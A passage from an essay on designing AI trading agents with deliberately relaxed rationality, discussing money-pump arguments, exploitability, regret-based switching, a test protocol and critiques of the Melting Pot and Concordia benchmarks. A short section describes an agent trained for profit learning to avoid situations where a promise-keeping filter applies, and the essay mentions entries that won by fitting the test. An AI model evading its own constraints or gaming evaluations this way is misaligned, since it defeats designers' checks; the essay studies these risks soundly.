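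A designer who estimated the loss from a record of the relaxed agent's deals would get $1,300 in all three cases, because the record shows ten deliveries each time and the agent could have refused to pay for any of them. Regret, as Loftin and colleagues define it, has the same weakness because it holds the partner's moves fixed, so the designer has to run both agents with partners that can react.

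The partner's earnings matter too. The supplier that stops after a missed payment earns $130 more from the relaxed agent than from the baseline, but only because the relaxed agent doesn't cheat it on the last deal. Few people would call that exploitation, but more would if the supplier learned that the agent always pays and began to send worse goods.

### Money pumps

Philosophers and economists have long argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences can be exploited by anyone who offers it the right trades. Suppose the vending agent compares supply contracts on three criteria and prefers whichever contract is better on two of them.

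| Contract | Price | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

The rule sounds sensible, but it makes the agent prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, examines whether such a cycle is irrational. With a fee of $1 per trade, the standard argument runs as follows:

1. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.
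2. If it prefers one contract to another, it will pay some small sum, here $1, to swap.
3. It accepts every swap it prefers, and its preferences stay the same throughout.
4. A trader can therefore swap the agent's A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and collect $1 each time.
5. The agent ends up with the contract it started with and $3 less, although it knew all the offers in advance and could have kept A for free.
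6. Preferences that lead an agent to do this are irrational.

The fifth premise requires the agent to know the offers because, as Gustafsson notes, losing to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. But this knowledge undermines the third premise. An agent that can foresee the last offer knows that it would pay a fee to swap B for A. Accepting the second swap would therefore leave it with A and three fees paid. It would rather have C, so it stops after swapping A for C.

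*Money-Pump Arguments* then shows that the trader can get round this by changing the order of the offers. The trader first offers to stop trading if the agent pays $1 to keep A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B, and if it refuses again, C. The agent could keep A for free by refusing every offer, but it knows that it would accept C at the end, so it would take B at the second offer. It prefers keeping A and losing $1 to getting B, so it pays at the start.

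This version also avoids a common objection to reasoning backwards from the last offer. As *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* explains, such reasoning usually assumes that an agent would still trust its rationality after making an irrational choice. Here, the dealing ends once the agent accepts an offer, so the argument doesn't rely on that assumption.

An agent can still escape by deciding in advance to refuse all three offers and sticking to the plan. *Money Pump with Foresight* considers such resolute choice and questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a defence of cyclic preferences. A designer can use it anyway, because a program that sticks to its plan doesn't lose the money, whether or not it counts as rational. A relaxation that makes an agent keep commitments could therefore protect it from some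 money pumps.

A defender of the agent could also reply that buying A for $1 is a different outcome when the agent could have kept A for free, much as taking the last apple in Sen's basket differs from taking one of two. Gustafsson would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference between them, so that this reply can't excuse every choice.

### Which relaxations a trader can exploit

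The money-pump argument directly concerns inconsistent preferences, but other relaxations can lose money too.

| Relaxation | Cyclic preferences? | How a partner could profit |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping every promise | No | Obtain a promise that is bad for the agent |
| Satisficing | No | Worsen the terms until they barely reach the threshold |
| Logit choice | No | Keep making slightly bad offers until the agent accepts some |
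| Forgetting | Not at any one time | Charge again for something the agent has paid for |
| Following moods | They may change between offers | Sell when the agent is fearful and buy back when it is calm |
| Taking the second-best option | Choices depend on the menu | Offer a menu with only one good option |

A partner can easily exploit the second-best agent without a cycle of trades, because whoever sets the agent's options decides how much it loses. If its only options are to keep $100 or hand it over, it hands over the $100. If the partner adds the option of handing over $1, the agent does that instead.

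Logit choice leaks money more slowly. Suppose a trader repeatedly asks the agent to pay *x* dollars for nothing. The agent agrees with probability 1/(1 + exp(β*x*)), so the trader's average gain per offer is

*x* / (1 + exp(β*x*))

The agent's average loss per offer is highest, at about 0.28/β, when *x* is about 1.28/β. With β = 1 per dollar, the trader gains most by asking for $1.28. The agent then accepts 22 per cent of the time and loses an average of 28 cents per offer, or about $280 over 1,000 offers. Raising β to 10 per dollar cuts the loss to about $28. The designer can also limit how many offers the agent considers from the same partner.

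A test for consistent preferences would catch the second-best rule but miss the payoff lost through logit choice. It would also miss a supplier that takes advantage of an agent's promises.

### Switching to self-protection

Another safeguard is to let the agent cooperate until doing so has cost it too much. Loftin and colleagues designed such an agent for two-player games with a fixed number of rounds:

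1. The designer chooses a convention for the game. It must be a Nash equilibrium of a single round that no other equilibrium beats for both players.
2. The agent follows its part of the convention and keeps a running total of its regret.
3. If the total reaches a threshold, the agent switches to fictitious play for all remaining rounds. This means that it chooses the best reply to how often its partner has taken each action so far.

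In this version, regret is what fictitious play would have earned against the partner's actual moves minus what the agent earned. Total regret stops growing once the agent switches, because the agent then makes the same moves fictitious play would.

The designer has to set the threshold high enough that two copies of the agent don't abandon their convention by accident. A convention may involve random moves, and a run of bad luck then looks like a partner's failure to cooperate. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, the game lasts *T* rounds, and δ is the acceptable probability of such an accident, the guaranteed limit on average regret per round is

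ε = 2√((2/*T*) × ln(4/δ)) + 1/*T*

The last term is there because the agent may add up to 1 point of regret in the round that takes it over the threshold. With δ at 5 per cent, the limits are:

| Rounds | Regret per round | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 188 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 593 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 5,922 |

The guarantee is useful in long games but gives almost no protection in short ones. For example, in a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 1 and a hare 0.5, the convention might be to hunt the stag while the partner always hunts hares. An agent following the convention earns nothing and adds about half a point of regret per round. In a 10,000-round game, it switches to hares after about 1,185 rounds. In a 100-round game, its regret never reaches the threshold of 59, so it hunts the stag alone until the end.

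The stag convention has no random moves, so the designer could have the agent switch as soon as its partner deviates. But then a single mistake would end the cooperation for good. Loftin and colleagues leave open how well their agents would cope with mistakes.

Requiring the convention to be an equilibrium of a single round also excludes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where the only permitted convention is for both players to keep their points. If a designer ignored this and chose giving as the convention, each gift would add a third of a point of regret, on a scale where the highest payoff is 1. Two agents that gave every time in a 10,000-round game would reach the threshold after about 1,780 rounds, and both would then start keeping their points, although neither had harmed the other. In a 100-round game, the limit is so loose that an agent could give every time to a partner that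 never gave anything back and still satisfy it.

Loftin and colleagues describe a second version for partners that change their behaviour to defeat the agent. It falls back on a learning rule that gradually shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more. The published limit for this version appears to contain a misprint, because one term grows with the number of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit comes to about 122 points per round, even though the scale runs only from 0 to 1.

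A designer could give other relaxations a similar limit. For example, the vending agent could stop extending trust to a supplier once the agent had earned $200 less from that supplier than the baseline usually earns from similar ones. A supplier that knew the limit could take just under $200 and then behave well, so the designer has to choose a sum the agent can afford to lose to every partner.

Cooperation between copies of an agent does not show that it will cooperate with others. Loftin and colleagues imagine agents that open with a secret sequence of moves and cooperate only with partners that do the same. Such agents would do very well with one another but could fail with any other partner.

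### A test protocol

A designer can test most relaxations in six steps:

1. Write down the goal, the rational baseline and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.
2. Start with the dial at the rational baseline and raise it in steps.
3. Add a control agent that has a changed goal and no relaxation.
4. Pair every version with copies of itself, maximisers, deliberate exploiters, unfamiliar programs and people.
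5. Record payoffs, how accurately partners forecast the agent, and whether people choose to go on dealing with it.
6. Repeat the tests after any further training.

Suppose the relaxation makes a fixed share of the vending agent's promises, chosen at random, binding. At 0 per cent, the agent is the rational baseline, and at 100 per cent it always pays. Each deal is now a one-off with a new supplier. Suppliers can see what share of its promises the agent has kept, but not whether the present one is binding. The table shows the agent's average earnings per deal in dollars, using illustrative numbers.

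| Partner | 0% binding | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, with one deal in each role | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Maximising supplier | 0 | 0 | 56 | 30 |
| Stranger that always delivers | 160 | 95 | 56 | 30 |
| Exploiter with poor goods | 0 | 25 | −14 | −40 |

The maximising supplier delivers only if it expects to recover its $100, which requires the agent to keep at least 77 per cent of its promises to pay $130. The exploiter's goods cost it only $50, so it delivers if the agent keeps more than 38 per cent. An agent that always pays therefore gives the exploiter $130 for goods that the agent can sell for $90.

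If 60 per cent of partners are maximisers, 20 per cent are strangers and 20 per cent are exploiters, the four versions earn $32, $24, $42 and $16 on average. The 80 per cent setting earns the most, but a designer who compared only the two extreme settings would see earnings halve and miss this gain. If 80 per cent are maximisers and the rest are split equally between strangers and exploiters, the averages are $16, $12, $49 and $23, so always paying now beats the baseline. The designer should therefore vary the mix of partners and report results separately for each kind. Hogg and Jennings's balanced and selfless firefighting agents also did worse as selfish agents became more common.

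The designer can repair this weakness by limiting the promise to goods that match their description. The exploiter then gains nothing by delivering, and in the first mix the agent that always pays earns $24 instead of $16. Real exploiters will find weaknesses the designer did not think of, so the designer should train new exploiters against each version of the agent while keeping that version fixed. The designer should also train exploiters against the baseline, because only the loss beyond the baseline's is due to the relaxation.

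#### The changed-goal control

A control agent that counts each dollar the supplier receives as worth $1.10 to itself would also pay every time in these deals, without binding promises, and would lose just as much to the exploiter. To tell the two agents apart, the designer could add a bank fee that leaves the supplier with only $100 of each $130 payment. The control stops paying because the supplier's $100 is worth only $110 to it, while the agent with binding promises still pays. If the control does as well as that agent with every kind of partner, the designer has no evidence that the relaxation was necessary.

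#### Forecasts and people

Before each payment, the designer asks the partner how likely the agent is to pay. The accuracy of these forecasts is commonly measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with payment counted as 1 and non-payment as 0. A lower score is better. A partner that knows the agent's record can score 0 when the agent never pays or always pays. The best score it can expect is 0.16 when the agent pays 80 per cent of the time and 0.25 when it pays 50 per cent of the time. The setting that earns the most in this example is therefore harder to predict than never paying or always paying. The designer should also collect forecasts from exploiters, because a low score means something different when an exploiter achieves it.

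Human participants should play for real money, and the designer should randomly assign them to versions of the agent. After several deals, each person can either sell to the agent again or take a guaranteed $105 in cash for the goods. Suppliers make an average profit of only $4 from the agent that keeps 80 per cent of its promises, so someone who cares only about money will take the cash, for a profit of $5. They make $30 from the agent that always pays. The designer can measure an agent's acceptability in dollars by raising the cash offer until people take it, which is harder to do with ratings of how trustworthy the agent seems.

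Small experiments will miss moderate differences. The designer needs about 170 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 65 per cent in the share of people who stay, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The designer should tell only some people that the agent's rationality has been relaxed, because knowing this may change how they treat the agent and how well they predict its behaviour.

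### Whether the relaxation survives training

Further training can unintentionally remove a relaxation. If a learned habit of keeping promises costs the agent money, the next round of training will tend to weaken the habit if it rewards money. This is especially likely when the training partners don't react to broken promises, since the habit then brings no benefit. Training for another purpose can also change behaviour. For example, small language models became less accurate after further training on ordinary conversations.

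Placing the relaxation in a separate module protects the rule, but the agent may learn to avoid situations where the rule applies. If a filter stops an agent trained for profit from breaking promises, the agent may stop making them. It would then have no broken promises on record, but no supplier would be willing to give it credit. A retest therefore has to count how often the rule applies as well as how often the agent obeys it.

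Suppose the agent kept 80 per cent of its promises before training. The designer can test the trained agent on 200 new cases in which breaking a promise would increase its payoff. With that many cases, chance will usually move the result by less than 6 percentage points, so a fall to 60 per cent would be clear evidence of a change. Some of the cases should be unlike those in the training data, because the agent may have learned to keep promises only in situations similar to those it trained on.

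### Melting Pot

Some existing large test suites for social behaviour cover parts of this protocol. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces more than 80 test scenarios for learning agents. Each scenario combines a game world with programs that the tested agents never encountered in training. The games include versions of the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt in which agents move around a map and collect items.

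Tested agents may form the majority or the minority, or every player may be a copy of the same agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved that way. The main score is the tested agents' average payoff, but researchers can also measure what happens to the unfamiliar programs around them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the focus on unfamiliar partners because agents that train together can adapt to one another so closely that they only appear to improve.

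Leibo and colleagues compared selfish and "prosocial" versions of three learning methods. The prosocial agents shared their rewards during training, so they are a control with a changed goal, not a relaxation. Overall, they scored lower than the selfish agents. In the stag hunt, two of the prosocial versions did about as well as their selfish counterparts in training but much worse with unfamiliar programs. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. But in Clean Up, where players must clean a shared river so berries can grow, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

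The prosocial agents scored lower partly because the main measure doesn't count the payoffs of the programs around them, which they usually raised. They may also have learned less efficiently, because the effects of an agent's own actions are hard to isolate when it shares in everyone's rewards.

Melting Pot's "exploiters" take the tested agent's place in a scenario and train there for their own payoff, which roughly estimates the highest possible score. They don't attack the tested agent. The programs that did exploit prosocial agents were part of the scenarios, and nobody had trained them against those agents.

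A high score may also have little to do with social ability. In a later Melting Pot contest, 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen scenarios, and the winner used hand-written rules for each game world. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the results with a statistical model that estimates abilities such as reciprocity and convention following. Some lower-scoring entries seemed better at both than higher-scoring ones. The top entries stood out for their "base chance", meant to capture how well an agent does when a scenario does not require these abilities.

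This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the model multiplies in the base chance once for every ability a scenario doesn't require. If a scenario requires none of the seven abilities, a base chance of 0.95 gives a predicted score of about 0.70. Because some abilities were relevant in only a few scenarios, the base chance will tend to follow an agent's overall score anyway. The model also predicted some entries poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those out of their comparison of abilities. The hand-written winner is clearer evidence that an entry could win by fitting the test.

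### The Concordia contest

Concordia applies a similar approach to language-model agents, which talk and act in text while another language model decides what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest with five settings, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between villages. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so they competed through the instructions and code they built around it.

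The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Agents did worse in scenarios that required them to persuade, negotiate or discourage antisocial behaviour. Only five entries did significantly better than the "rational agent" that the organisers included for comparison. That agent came 16th of 26 by Elo rating, which ranks players by their wins and losses.

This result is weak evidence for relaxing rationality, even though an agent designed to be averse to losses came fifth. That agent gave every possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the one with the lowest expected loss. It finished 85 points ahead of the rational agent, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 62 per cent of the time. But another entry with loss aversion in its name came 18th, almost level with the rational agent. The entries also differed in many other ways, and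 nobody ran the fifth-placed agent with its loss aversion switched off.

The rational agent is also a doubtful baseline for rationality. Smith and colleagues do not explain how it chooses, and a small language model called a rational agent may be far from maximising anything. The organisers also designed most of the contest's scenarios so that agents would do well for themselves by finding opportunities to cooperate. A capable maximiser should therefore cooperate in them too. A low score may show that an agent failed to recognise its own interest, which is little evidence about whether it should sometimes act against that interest.

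The rankings also changed with the partners. The six finalists, including the rational agent, played one another in a last round. The entry that had led the earlier Elo ranking came last in the final Elo ranking, and the entry that had been fourth won. Several teams reported much better scores on the practice scenarios than on the unseen ones, which suggests they had adapted their agents too closely to the practice set.

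| Part of the protocol | Melting Pot | Concordia contest |
|---|---|---|
| Dial raised from a rational baseline | No | No |
| Same agent with the relaxation off | No, but selfish versions of the prosocial agents | No, only a separate "rational agent" |
| Changed-goal control | Yes, in the 2021 tests | No |
| Copies and unfamiliar programs | Yes | Yes |
| Exploiters trained against each agent | No | No |
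| Human partners | No | No |
| Partners' forecasts | No | No |
| Retest after further training | No | No |

A designer could still save much work by testing different degrees of relaxation in these suites, since the code for both is public. Testing five settings of the same agent, each as a majority and as a minority, would show whether the relaxation helps or hurts with partners the designer did not choose. CoopEval comes slightly closer to this than either contest because it tested one model with its reasoning on and off, but it too mostly compared different models. The designer would have to run separate experiments for exploiters, forecasts and human partners.
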